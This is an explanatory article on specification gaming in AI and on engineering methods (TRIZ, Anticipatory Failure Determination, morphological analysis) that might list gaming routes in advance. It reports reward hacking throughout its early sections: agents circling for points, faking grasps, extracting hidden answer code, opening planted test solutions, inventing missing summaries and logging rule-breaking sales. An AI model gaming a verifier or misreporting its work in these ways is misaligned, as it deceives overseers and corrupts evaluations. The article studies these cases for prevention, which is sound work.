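# Structured invention methods for anticipating specification gaming

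## What is specification gaming, and what counts as anticipating it?

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the result its designers intended. It arises in AI because developers build systems largely by search. A program tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, and a behaviour can score well for reasons nobody had in mind. A developer who could list those reasons before the search began could rule some of them out.

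Three procedures that engineers use to make invention depend less on inspiration might produce such a list. TRIZ, a Soviet method, reuses solution patterns that its developers extracted from patents. Analysts can also run it in reverse to invent ways a system could fail. Morphological analysis lists a problem's parameters and the values each can take, then examines every consistent combination. Design-space enumeration generates all the designs or behaviours that a stated model allows, or a sample chosen to cover them. Nobody appears to have published a trial of TRIZ or morphological analysis on specification gaming, so much of the evidence about them is indirect.

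### Specification, optimizer, verifier

The specification is the objective as written or coded. It may be a reward function (a formula that turns behaviour into a number), a suite of tests that a program must pass, a scoring rule or a plain instruction. The optimizer is whatever searches for high-scoring behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm varies candidates and keeps the best, while a reinforcement learner tries things and repeats what earned reward. An agent built on a language model can also read the task and reason about it. OpenAI has described training checkpoints of several leading models that reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader will reward. The verifier decides whether an attempt earns the score, and can be code, another model or a person.

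*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained on automatically checked answers and defines gaming with two yes-or-no labels. For any response, R = 1 if the verifier accepts it, and c = 1 if it is correct, meaning it does the intended task. Gaming means R = 1 and c = 0. The paper's example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit.

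The label c is awkward because it depends on what the people who set the task had in mind. In NIST's *Background*, a page on AI evaluation from the US standards agency, the test is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that the solution was off limits. Plain failure, such as a robot falling over, is not specification gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that began a master list of cases, reserves the term for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions.

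### The boat and the claw

By 2020, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had collected around 60 cases of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses several of them, including OpenAI experiments with a boat and a robotic claw.

OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed the score would still reflect that aim. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the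 track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The claw example comes from an attempt to train an agent without a hand-written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the goal. The software fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that function. When the goal was to grasp an object, the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp because the judges saw a flat picture from a single viewpoint. The team addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

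*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) sorts such cases by where the fault lies. In some, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, and the agent scores through legal moves. In others, the rule is reasonable but the environment permits moves the designers never intended, often through a bug. In one such case from the DeepMind collection, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Developers usually repair a bad rule by changing what earns reward, and a permissive environment by fixing bugs or enforcing constraints they had left unstated.

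Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. They classify the boat as a case of flawed scoring rules, but they also think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon or if the targets had been placed slightly differently. One could blame the claw case on the camera's position as easily as on the judges' standard. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment. Somebody drawing up a list therefore can't rely on reading the reward function line by line, because features of the environment such as the lagoon don't appear in it.

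### Why list the routes beforehand?

One reason is that training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are gamed. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). Training pushes p up regardless of q. Suppose acceptance rises from 60 to 80 percent while the gamed share of accepted responses rises from 10 to 50 percent. The developer sees reward rise, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 54 to 40 percent. Moya and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model of training, reward rises while correctness falls over some period exactly when, at some moment, p·(dq/dt) exceeds (1 − q)·(dp/dt), that is, when the loss from the shift towards gaming exceeds the gain from rising acceptance. Gaming can also reinforce itself, since gamed responses contribute to each update in proportion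 to their share of accepted responses, although this growth may not continue.

The developer also cannot count on spotting this in the training record. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct; in the other, some are gamed. The prompts, responses and rewards follow the same distribution in both, so a monitor that has only this record cannot tell them apart, however long the record is. Information about correctness has to come from outside the record, and Moya and colleagues test an audit that establishes the true labels of some accepted responses. Auditors could use a list of routes to gaming, drawn up in advance, to decide where to look. This is an inference from the paper's result; Moya and colleagues did not test it.

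The other reason is that gaming corrupts measurement. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a human would need. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Gaming also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that keeps to the intent of the instructions is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

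### How common is it?

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. They built eight settings where such gaming is possible and tested leading models from 2025 in them.

In the data-entry setting, the model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking script checks only the format of each entry. The model games the task if it invents the missing summary without noting that the file was empty. In the sales setting, the model is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and the one valid sale is worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by logging sales that break the rules. Two settings use programming problems in which one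 test is deliberately wrong, so a program can pass every test only by giving a wrong answer. The customer-service setting tests whether the model leaves out the link to a rating form more often when the customer has been rude than when the customer has not.

Every model gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. In all four pairs of openly available models compared, the version after reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed more than the version before it, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to game them.

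These rates come from tests that deliberately left models a way to cheat, and rates on ordinary benchmarks are lower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for successes due to certain kinds of cheating. They found them in 0.1 to 0.3 percent of logs on two public benchmarks and in 4.8 percent on an internal benchmark about software vulnerabilities. These percentages are all lower bounds.

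The models have also changed since 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents 89 command-line tasks, placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests within their reach, and logged every access to those files. Five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the files in 23 to 48 percent of the tasks when the prompt contained no warning. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* on findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so none of these rates should be applied to the current generation.

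### Three grades of anticipation

A developer can anticipate specification gaming at three levels. The weakest is naming the flaw class, a general kind of weakness such as a verifier that trusts output the agent can change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, which derives eight recurring flaw patterns from past incidents and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. The next level is naming the route, which means identifying which part of a particular specification the optimizer will use, and how. The strongest is producing a working exploit, an instance of the route that earns the score when run.

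Suppose the claw team had drawn up a list of possible flaws before training, and one entry was that a person judging from video may approve a grasp that only looks like one. Under it, the team wrote that the claw might toss the ball upwards just as the clip ends, or scoop it up without closing its fingers. The team therefore lengthened the clips and told the judges to look for closed fingers, but the agent still passed by closing the claw in front of the ball. The team had met the first grade of anticipation by identifying the right flaw class, but not the second, because it missed the route the agent took. As a result, it made the wrong repairs. Had it written "the claw sits on the line between the camera and the ball", the obvious repair would have been to add depth lines or a second camera.

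Even that entry would not have been an exploit until somebody posed the claw on the line, showed the clips to judges and found that the judges preferred those clips. The judges might have noticed that the ball never moved.

Roth and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much the grade matters. They repeated their runs with increasingly specific warnings. After a general request to avoid unintended solutions, four of the five models still opened the planted files in 12 to 25 percent of tasks. Their rates fell below 6 percent when the warning mentioned an information leak, which is roughly a flaw class, and below 4 percent when it told them to keep away from files with solutions or tests, which is close to a route. The fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed at 52 percent under the warning about a leak and dropped to 7 percent only when the prompt named the files. However, the experimenters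 knew the route because they had planted it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who tried similar prompts, point out that a developer in a real deployment would probably not know every possible exploit, and so could not write warnings that specific.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers measure how good a list is. Recall is the share of all gaming routes, including those that appear later, that the list named in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of listed routes that turn out not to work. Suppose a developer lists 40 routes, tests them all, and finds that 10 earn the score. Training then turns up 4 more that weren't on the list. Recall is 10 out of 14, or 71 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Any routes that nobody has found yet would add to the 14 but not to the 10, so counting them could only lower recall.

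Neither number means much alone. A list can reach high recall by naming everything, but then someone has to test a great many entries. A list with one well-chosen entry can have no false alarms and still miss nearly every route. The grade of specificity also has to be fixed, because "The verifier might accept something wrong" covers every recorded case of gaming but would not have helped the claw team decide where to put the camera.

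It is also hard to decide which behaviors to count as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it on the same spectrum as Move 37, which surprised experts and proved pivotal in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to score, and the researchers know of no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Two developers who disagree about what they wanted will therefore compute different recalls for the same list.

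## How does TRIZ work, and how is it used to invent failures?

TRIZ is the Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving". The Soviet inventor Genrich Altshuller worked on it from 1946 until bad health forced him to retire in 1985, according to *What Is TRIZ?* by Where Innovation Begins, a company that sells the method.

Altshuller studied patents, concentrating on those that overcame a conflict between two requirements and passing over those that merely tuned an existing design. According to *Inventive principle*, a page from the International TRIZ Association (MATRIZ), he classified thousands of patents and found that inventors in different fields had often resolved similar conflicts in similar ways, which he condensed into 40 inventive principles. Writers on TRIZ often put the number of patents at about 40,000, but Souchkov (2018) points out in *Glossary of TRIZ and TRIZ-related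 Terms* that no known reference proves this figure. The 40 principles are probably best treated as a catalogue compiled by one very experienced reader of patents.

### The parts of TRIZ, worked on a fan

A worked problem on metodolog.ru (2000) concerns a fan whose impeller, the spinning part, can burst. A containment ring around the impeller catches the fragments. The ring has to be strong, but making it stronger also makes it heavier.

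In TRIZ this is a technical contradiction: improving one property of a system makes another unacceptably worse. In ARIZ, the standard procedure for hard problems, the analyst first writes down the contradiction in both directions, without specialist terms. MATRIZ's *ARIZ 85 C* (2025) has a template for this, which might read as follows for the fan. A system for moving air includes an impeller, a ring and air. If the ring is thick, it stops the fragments but weighs too much. If the ring is thin, it weighs little but lets fragments through. It is necessary, with minimum changes to the system, to stop the fragments without making the ring too heavy.

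The analyst can then narrow this to a physical contradiction, in which one property must have two values at once. Here the ring must be both thick and thin. The analyst tries to separate the two demands instead of settling for a medium thickness. Separation in space might give a ring that is thick only in the plane where fragments fly. Separation in time might give a light sleeve that tightens when the impeller starts to break up.

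TRIZ also has a lookup table for technical contradictions, called the contradiction matrix. Its rows list 39 general parameters to improve, and its columns list the same 39 as things that get worse (MATRIZ, *Contradiction matrix*). Each cell gives the numbers of up to four inventive principles, and some cells are empty. The parameters include strength, weight of a stationary object, loss of information and measurement accuracy (Slovak University of Technology, *Contradiction Matrix*). The fan designer would look in the row for strength and the column for weight.

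The principles are short and abstract. One is to divide an object into independent parts, which fits the fan write-up's idea of using several slow fans instead of one fast one. Another is to change from uniform to composite materials, which might suggest a ring wound from fibre. A third is to prepare emergency equipment for an unreliable object, and the ring already serves that purpose. *Assessing The Accuracy Of The Contradiction Matrix For Recent Mechanical Inventions* reports that users have complained about the matrix, mostly because it is out of date. MATRIZ advises anyone dissatisfied with a cell's suggestions to try the other principles.

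The ideal final result is the required result at no cost and with no side effects. It may be physically impossible, but stating it helps to loosen the habits of thought that come with experience, which TRIZ writers call psychological inertia. For the fan, the ideal is an impeller that can't burst and needs no ring.

To get closer to the ideal, the analyst lists resources, meaning anything already in or around the system that could be used. The fan's resources include the material of the ring and the impeller, other objects nearby, the airflow, and mechanical, electrical and magnetic energy. If the fan sits inside a sturdy cabinet, for example, the cabinet might stop the fragments, making the ring unnecessary.

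The last part is the substance-field model, a diagram of two "substances" and the "field" through which one acts on the other. A substance can be any component, and a field any transfer of energy, such as friction or heat. In the fan, the substances are a fragment and the nearby equipment it damages, and the field is mechanical force. The ring is a third substance placed between the two. The designer can also use the diagram to find other places to intervene, such as the force, which a slower impeller would reduce.

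*Revealing Design Flaws at Different Stages of Product Development* (Kosse, 2010) applies such a model to an insurance dispute. Floodwater had stood for two days around the bolsters (the oil-filled bearing housings of spinning spindles) in a carpet-yarn factory. The insurer argued that nothing showed water had got inside. Kosse's ideal final result was that trapped water would make itself visible. In the model, water touched the inner surface but left too faint a trace, so the model needed a third substance that reacts with water. Petrol stations use such a paste to find water in their tanks. Kosse smeared it inside a bolster and stood the bolster in a barrel of water. The paste turned from turquoise to purple.

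None of these tools can confirm that an idea will work. *Tool 13*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), presents TRIZ as a way to get unstuck and brainstorm alternatives.

### From sabotage to failure prediction

Voluslav Mitrofanov, who founded the Leningrad University of Technical Creativity, solved research problems with what he called the opposite experiment. *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage* (Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov, 2018) reports that his student Boris Zlotin turned this into subversion analysis in 1977 and developed it with Alla Zusman in 1984. An engineer who cannot find out why a part keeps cracking asks instead how to crack it on purpose. The answer has to work under the part's actual operating conditions, because a method that needs something the factory doesn't contain cannot explain the cracks.

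In *An Interview with Boris Zlotin* (Slocum, 1998), Zlotin says he came across TRIZ in 1974, when he was a test engineer facing a 24-hour train journey and bought Altshuller's book because there was little else to read. Its promise to improve his problem-solving offended him, and he nearly threw it off the train. He then used it to solve a problem in an hour that had been open for two and a half years.

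Zlotin and Zusman belonged to a group of TRIZ specialists in Kishinev, Moldova, whose members emigrated to the United States in 1992. The method became Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD), and the firm Ideation International sold software for it. Stan Kaplan presented it to American quality engineers in a 1997 conference paper, *Finding Failures before They Find Us*, and in 1999 published a book on it with Zlotin, Zusman and Svetlana Visnepolschi. The book separates AFD-1, for explaining past failures, from AFD-2, for predicting future ones. Yun, Song and colleagues write in *A Study of Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) based on Scenario Analysis Methods* that both change the question from "why does it happen?" to "how can I make it happen?"

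### Failure prediction, step by step

Chybowski and colleagues list the steps of AFD-2. Kosse's example illustrates most of them, applying a slightly different version of the method to a mechanism that opens the sliding door of a furnace.

The analyst first states the problem and describes the success scenario, meaning what happens when everything works. In Kosse's mechanism, a small gear drives a toothed bar (the rack), which pulls the door open by a chain. Two rollers support the rack, there is plenty of grease, and a clutch limits the turning force. For larger systems, *New Risk Assessment for Innovation Management* (Zeihsel, Thurnes and Visnepolschi, 2012) uses a diagram of functions and the links between them, then concentrates on the points where many links meet.

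The next step is to state the inverted problem. Kosse's inverted problem is to make the mechanism fail. He then amplifies it by requiring the failure to be catastrophic and to severely damage the teeth.

The analyst lists the obvious failures before trying to invent less obvious ones. Mechanisms like this usually fail from poor lubrication or overload, but the grease and the clutch seemed to prevent both.

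Kosse went through the resources by kind. The substances were steel, grease and air. The spaces included small gaps around the rollers and the half metre that the rack could travel in either direction. The fields included gravity. From these he worked out how the mechanism could fail. When the rack moves far to one side, only one roller supports it. The gaps let it tilt under its own weight, and it acts as a lever that presses hard on the gear. The clutch limits turning force but not this sideways load. Kosse found the flaw before anyone had built the mechanism, so his prediction is plausible but unconfirmed.

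If the analyst can't find a failure from the resources alone, they turn to the knowledge base, which consists of checklists, such as typical hazardous materials and processes, and short prompts called operators. Ungvari's *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet* lists some of the headings, including turning a harmless object into a source of danger and destroying the system's resistance to an effect. Zeihsel and colleagues also generate prompts mechanically from the system diagram. For a truck's fuel tank, one prompt is to use the resources of the fuel-level sensor to damage the tank, and the next is the reverse. A system with ten parts has 90 such ordered pairs. The analyst still has to search for a failure that fits each prompt.

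The analyst then invents failures by naming a general way to produce the harm, working out what stands in its way, describing the ideal conditions for the harm, and looking for a way to bring them about. Zeihsel and colleagues describe a North American chemical plant that called in AFD specialists over a leak of harmless but bad-smelling gas near a school. The specialists asked how to blow up the gasholder, which held more than 100 tons of liquefied gas. Staff thought this was a fantasy. But the plant had a second gasholder, and the two gases reacted explosively, as they were meant to in the reactor they fed. The general way to cause an explosion was therefore to mix the gases outside the reactor, and the obstacle was that they were in separate tanks. However, the tanks shared a ventilation line with two valves. If either valve closed, the gases could mix in the tank with the lower pressure,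 and human error or a computer fault could close a valve at any time.

Next, the analyst looks for ways to intensify the failure, often by combining it with others, and for ways to mask it until it is too late. At the chemical plant, ten years without an incident had hidden the danger of the valves. Installers had needed them to test one part of the plant separately, removing them afterwards was expensive, and regular safety checks never identified them as dangerous.

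The analyst then assesses the list and prevents the most important failures. Zeihsel and colleagues consider the probability of an exotic failure too hard to estimate, so they check whether the resources it needs are available. Prevention often means removing one of those resources. The plant, for example, welded a rod to the manual valve so that nobody could turn it, and disconnected the automatic valve's wires. For the furnace door, Kosse proposed adding rollers or mounting the rack vertically so that its weight would hang from the chain.

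An analyst can also invert TRIZ's tools instead of the goal. *Anticipating Failures with Substance-Field Inversion* (Ruhe, 2003) turns six TRIZ techniques for stopping a harmful action into six ways to impair a useful one. Ruhe, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, applied them to the part of a new printer that pushes finished pages into the tray. One prediction was that pages already in the tray would resist the next page and make it buckle. This fault occurred in testing, and the designers reduced it to a negligible level. Ruhe acknowledges that the six techniques cover only cases in which the useful action is not completed.

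### A ship that makes its own bubbles

Chybowski and colleagues applied a related procedure, xTRIZ, to a device that existed only as a concept. Heaters in a ship's hull, below the waterline, would boil seawater into bubbles. The bubbles would clean growth off the hull and surround it with a layer of gas to reduce resistance. Chybowski had applied for a patent on the device, and Souchkov had developed xTRIZ, so the test was not independent.

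In xTRIZ, the analyst models the system as a set of functions, each of the form "this part does this to that part", and checks which pairs of a function and a resource could create a failure. The team listed 14 functions, such as "control unit controls supply unit" and "heaters heat water", and 31 resources, including the time since the last maintenance, the ship's inertia and data on water depth. That makes 434 possible pairs. The published table matches failures to functions but not to resources, so it doesn't show how many pairs the team considered.

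The team then looked for indirect failures, such as a swimmer entering the bubbles, and for failures that follow from an accident, such as running aground. After merging duplicates, it had 18 potential failures. It scored each from 0 to 1 on eight criteria: probability, disruption to the process, damage to people, damage to the device, damage to the surrounding system, damage to the environment, cost, and likelihood of recurrence. It then ranked the failures by the simple sum of their scores.

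| Rank | Potential failure | Probability score | Sum of all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water floods compartments of the hull | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | The operator stops supervising the system | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | Heaters suffer serious mechanical damage | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | A heater is lost | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | The operator gets an electric shock | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 6 | Bubbles create waves that increase noise | 1.0 | 4.1 |
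| 7 | A person or animal dies in the water | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | A heater burns the operator | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | Heaters overheat and burn out | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | Bubbles damage the hull through cavitation | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The list of failures is more convincing than their ranking. The death of a person or animal in the water scored 0.0 for damage to people. A score of 1.0 would have moved it from seventh place to third. Because the scores are added, a low probability also barely lowers a failure's total. Multiplying the probability by the sum of the other seven scores would move flooding from first place to thirteenth and put the inattentive operator first.

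Many of the 18 entries are also ordinary. An engineer asked what could go wrong with underwater heaters would presumably mention overheating and electric shock without any method. The swimmer is better evidence that the procedure helps, because a swimmer has no function in the design and is therefore easier to overlook. The device did not exist, so the team had no real failures to compare with its list.

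### The quarrel with FMEA and HAZOP

Engineers already had systematic ways to look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes the parts or functions of a design, asks how each might fail, and rates each failure's severity, likelihood, and chance of being detected. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant line by line and asks what would happen if conditions departed from their design values.

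Ungvari argues that both methods reason from design intent. The team starts from what the system is supposed to do and considers the absence of that function. It therefore overlooks functions that the designers would have prohibited, and functions that the system performs too weakly or too strongly. His example is a handgun, whose function is to shoot a bullet. A conventional analysis looks for ways in which it might not shoot. It would leave out children shooting other children at school, which the designers didn't intend but which involves no malfunction. He also says that the search for failures is just brainstorming by people who share the designers' outlook and don't like to admit that their designs are prone to fail. In his view, the most serious drawback is that the older methods include no inventive way to solve the problems they find, so the fixes often make a design more expensive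 or more complex.

This case comes almost entirely from people with a stake in AFD. Ungvari's fact sheet promotes the software. Clarke, who complains that the older methods offer no structured way to find root causes, and Visnepolschi both wrote as employees of Ideation International.

A user of HAZOP could answer part of the charge about design intent by describing a review. The TRIZ consultant Hipple (2006), in *Predictive Failure Analysis*, describes one for a scrubber, a device that cleans waste gas, in which acid should flow at 20 gallons a minute. The team asks what would happen at 18 gallons, at 22 and at none. These are the questions about insufficient and excessive function that Ungvari says go unasked. HAZOP's standard prompts also include "reverse" and "other than", which at least invite a team to consider what the design was not meant to do.

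Slow, detailed work also has its own value, and AFD's advocates mostly accept this. Hipple finds the reviews exhausting but says their detail is legally required and needed to spot specific design errors. Zeihsel and colleagues call FMEA hugely useful for failures that are partly expected, and concede that engineers don't use AFD very often. Ungvari expects the older methods to keep working well and suggests adding AFD to them.

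The remaining criticism of HAZOP is that a team checking for deviations from a design seldom questions the design itself. In Hipple's case, a scrubber had released sulfur trioxide, a hazardous gas, despite several HAZOP reviews in the previous year. The acid had become too concentrated and had frozen. Hipple asked the client's engineers how to guarantee a leak. They suggested high pressure and loss of control, until one of them said "a hole". The group then asked why the plant had a vent at all. The vent released gas that workers bubbled through a storage tank to measure its level. The group concluded that an instrument outside the tank could measure the level instead, which would make both the vent and the scrubber unnecessary. The leak had already happened when the group met, so the case doesn't show that the inverted question would have predicted it. Testing whether AFD finds more failures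 than an unaided team requires controlled trials.

### From making it fail to making it score

An optimizer works much as an AFD analyst does. It starts with an outcome to reach and an existing system, and it can use anything in that system to reach the outcome. Design intent limits the search only if somebody has written it into the specification or the optimizer has learned it. In OpenAI's boat race, the agent used the space in the lagoon and the time the targets took to reappear. The robotic claw used the line of sight between the camera and the object. Kosse's method would class all of these as resources of space or time.

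The optimizer, however, is trained to score highly, not to fail. Suppose an analyst had applied AFD to the boat race with the inverted problem "make the boat fail to finish". Good answers would include running aground and stalling at the start, but these earn few points or none, so a learning agent would soon abandon them. Amplifying the problem, as Kosse did, makes the mismatch worse, because a more complete wreck scores lower. AFD-2 requires only that the intended result be missing, whereas gaming also requires the verifier's approval.

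The example in the AFD literature closest to specification gaming is probably Ungvari's handgun, which does exactly what its makers built it to do but produces an outcome they never wanted. Ruhe's inverted techniques are the furthest from gaming because they find interrupted functions, while in a typical case of gaming the function that earns the score runs perfectly.

A low probability score, like the 0.1 that Chybowski and colleagues gave to flooding, would also be a poor reason to put a gaming route far down the list. The valves at the chemical plant needed a mistake or a computer fault to close them, and such events might be years apart. But an optimizer that finds a rare combination once by chance, and is rewarded for it, will repeat it until it is routine. It matters more whether the optimizer can reach the necessary resources and whether its search is likely to come across them.

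The question therefore changes from "How can I make this system fail?" to "Using only what the optimizer can reach, how could it get a high score without producing the intended result?" The analyst needs two success scenarios, one for the score and one for the intended result, and looks for places where they diverge. In the amplification step, the analyst looks for ways to increase the score instead of the damage. Masking comes late in AFD-2, but here it is part of the problem from the start, because a failure that the verifier detects adds nothing to the score.

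## How do morphological analysis and design-space enumeration work?

In morphological analysis, the analyst sets the boundaries of the search first, then counts the possibilities and sees which ones nobody has examined. An analyst using TRIZ works from prompts instead, and tends to stop when the ideas run out. Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. Biologists and geologists already used the word "morphology" for the study of form, and Zwicky extended it to the structure of any complicated problem that numbers alone don't capture.

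### Zwicky's grid

Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, retell Zwicky's teaching example from 1948, the design of a telescope. The designer lists every feature that matters (the parameters) and the values each can take. One parameter is the recording device, which might be a photographic plate, an ionisation chamber or a photocell. Another is whether the optics reflect, refract or diffract the light. A third is the ratio of the energy entering the telescope to the energy the recording device absorbs, which can be above one, below one or close to one. Picking one value for each parameter gives a type of telescope, so these three parameters alone give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 types. The designer checks every type, discards the impossible ones and assesses how well the rest would perform.

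The designer has to discard nonsensical combinations, which is awkward because the strange ones are the reason for doing the exercise and may also look like nonsense at first.

Early in the Second World War, Zwicky joined the scientists who founded Aerojet, a Californian rocket company, and became its research director, according to TIME's *Missed Swiss*. One of his best-known grids classifies ways of propelling a vehicle. The version in his 1962 book has six parameters, with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, which makes 576 types of engine.

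Writers on forecasting often repeat a story that Zwicky drew up such a grid in 1943, and that it contained the German V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket while both were still secret. The 1962 book came out long after both weapons had flown, so it can't confirm this. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of foresight. A grid of every combination of basic engine features has high recall and a high false-alarm rate, because it contains most of the engines that anyone later builds along with many that nobody does. To warn the Allies, Zwicky would have had to pick those two cells out of hundreds.

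The National Academies' *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) generalises Zwicky's idea to aircraft propulsion. The committee warns that some of the ideas violate physical principles and others may never be practical.

### Checking pairs instead of combinations

A set of k parameters with v values each gives v^k combinations, so each new parameter multiplies the total by v. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven parameters with six values each, which make 279,936 combinations. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has worked on a computer-aided form of the method since the 1990s.

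There are too many combinations to judge one at a time, so the analyst judges pairs of values. If two values can't occur together, the analyst removes every combination that contains both. With k parameters of v values each, there are ½k(k−1) pairs of parameters and v² pairs of values for each, so the analyst makes ½k(k−1)v² judgements. For seven parameters with six values each, that is 21 × 36 = 756. Ruling out one pair of values removes one in every 36 combinations, or 7,776 of them.

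Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, compares the two totals for parameters with four values each:

| Parameters | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 48 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 160 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 336 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 576 |

Ritchey's claim that a grid of 100,000 combinations needs no more than a few hundred judgements is true only if each parameter has few values. Five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 combinations but need 1,000 judgements.

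An invented example shows the whole procedure. Somebody wants to water a vegetable bed while away on holiday, and fills in this grid:

| Water source | What moves the water | Electricity | What controls the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | Mains pressure | Wall socket | Clockwork timer |
| Raised tank | Gravity | Solar panel without a battery | Electronic soil sensor |
| Pond below the bed | Electric pump | None | Nothing (it never stops) |

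The 81 combinations contain 54 different pairs to judge, and six of those pairs can't work. Mains pressure doesn't reach the tank or the pond. Gravity can't lift water out of the pond, and it doesn't drive a tap. Neither the pump nor the sensor works without electricity. Removing every combination that contains one of these six pairs leaves 34: 8 that use mains pressure, 8 that use gravity and 18 that use the pump.

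Three of the 34 still don't work. They combine the pump, the solar panel and a flow that never stops, but the panel produces nothing at night, so the pump would stop. Any two of these values can work together. A pump can run on solar power during the day, a pump on a wall socket can run without a break, and water from a raised tank can flow without a break in a garden that has a solar panel. Checking pairs can't catch a conflict that appears only when all three values are combined, so somebody still has to examine the remaining combinations.

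The grid also cannot include a value that nobody wrote down. A cotton wick, which draws water along by capillary action, is missing from all 81 combinations because nobody listed it in the second column.

### What counts as inconsistent?

In Ritchey's version, an impartial facilitator asks a group of specialists whether the two values in each pair can coexist. The group marks the pair as a good fit, possible but not ideal, or impossible, and records its reasons. The first attempt usually reveals that some parameters were too vague or too coarse, and the group rewrites them. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" for this reason. The check typically removes 90 or even 99 percent of the combinations.

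A pair can fail for three reasons. Some pairs contradict each other by definition. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelter of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world. For example, a disaster plan can't rely on preventing earthquakes, because nobody can prevent them yet. Other failing pairs are possible but undesirable. Ritchey gives an example from a grid of Swedish rescue services' readiness for accidents with hazardous materials, which had 768 combinations and 144 pairs to judge. The fire chiefs said that a service could well receive specialised equipment without the training to use it, but that this would be bad policy, so the group removed the pair.

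An analyst looking for failures should keep pairs like this, because a crew with equipment it can't use is a failure worth listing. Ritchey reports that such mismatches had caused trouble before. He also lets a group remove pairs that are merely very improbable, which is just as risky here because an optimizer can produce a rare combination routinely.

Ritchey warns that newcomers rule out too many combinations. They often see a direct conflict between two parameters that constrain each other only through a third, so they discard combinations that could occur. This mistake is more serious for an analyst listing failures than for a designer looking for ideas, because the analyst will miss some failures, and the gaps are hard to notice when the list still looks systematic.

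Analysts also commonly discard combinations that have been rare in the past. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cross types of attacker, target and attack to get 560 kinds of cyberattack. They then remove the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that past data show to be common. From the rest they choose scenarios in which language models would help the attackers most. Favouring common attacks is sensible for estimating the total damage from cyberattacks, since common attacks presumably cause much of it. It works less well for finding surprises, because past data don't include them. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by including some novel elements.

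### A grid of AI futures

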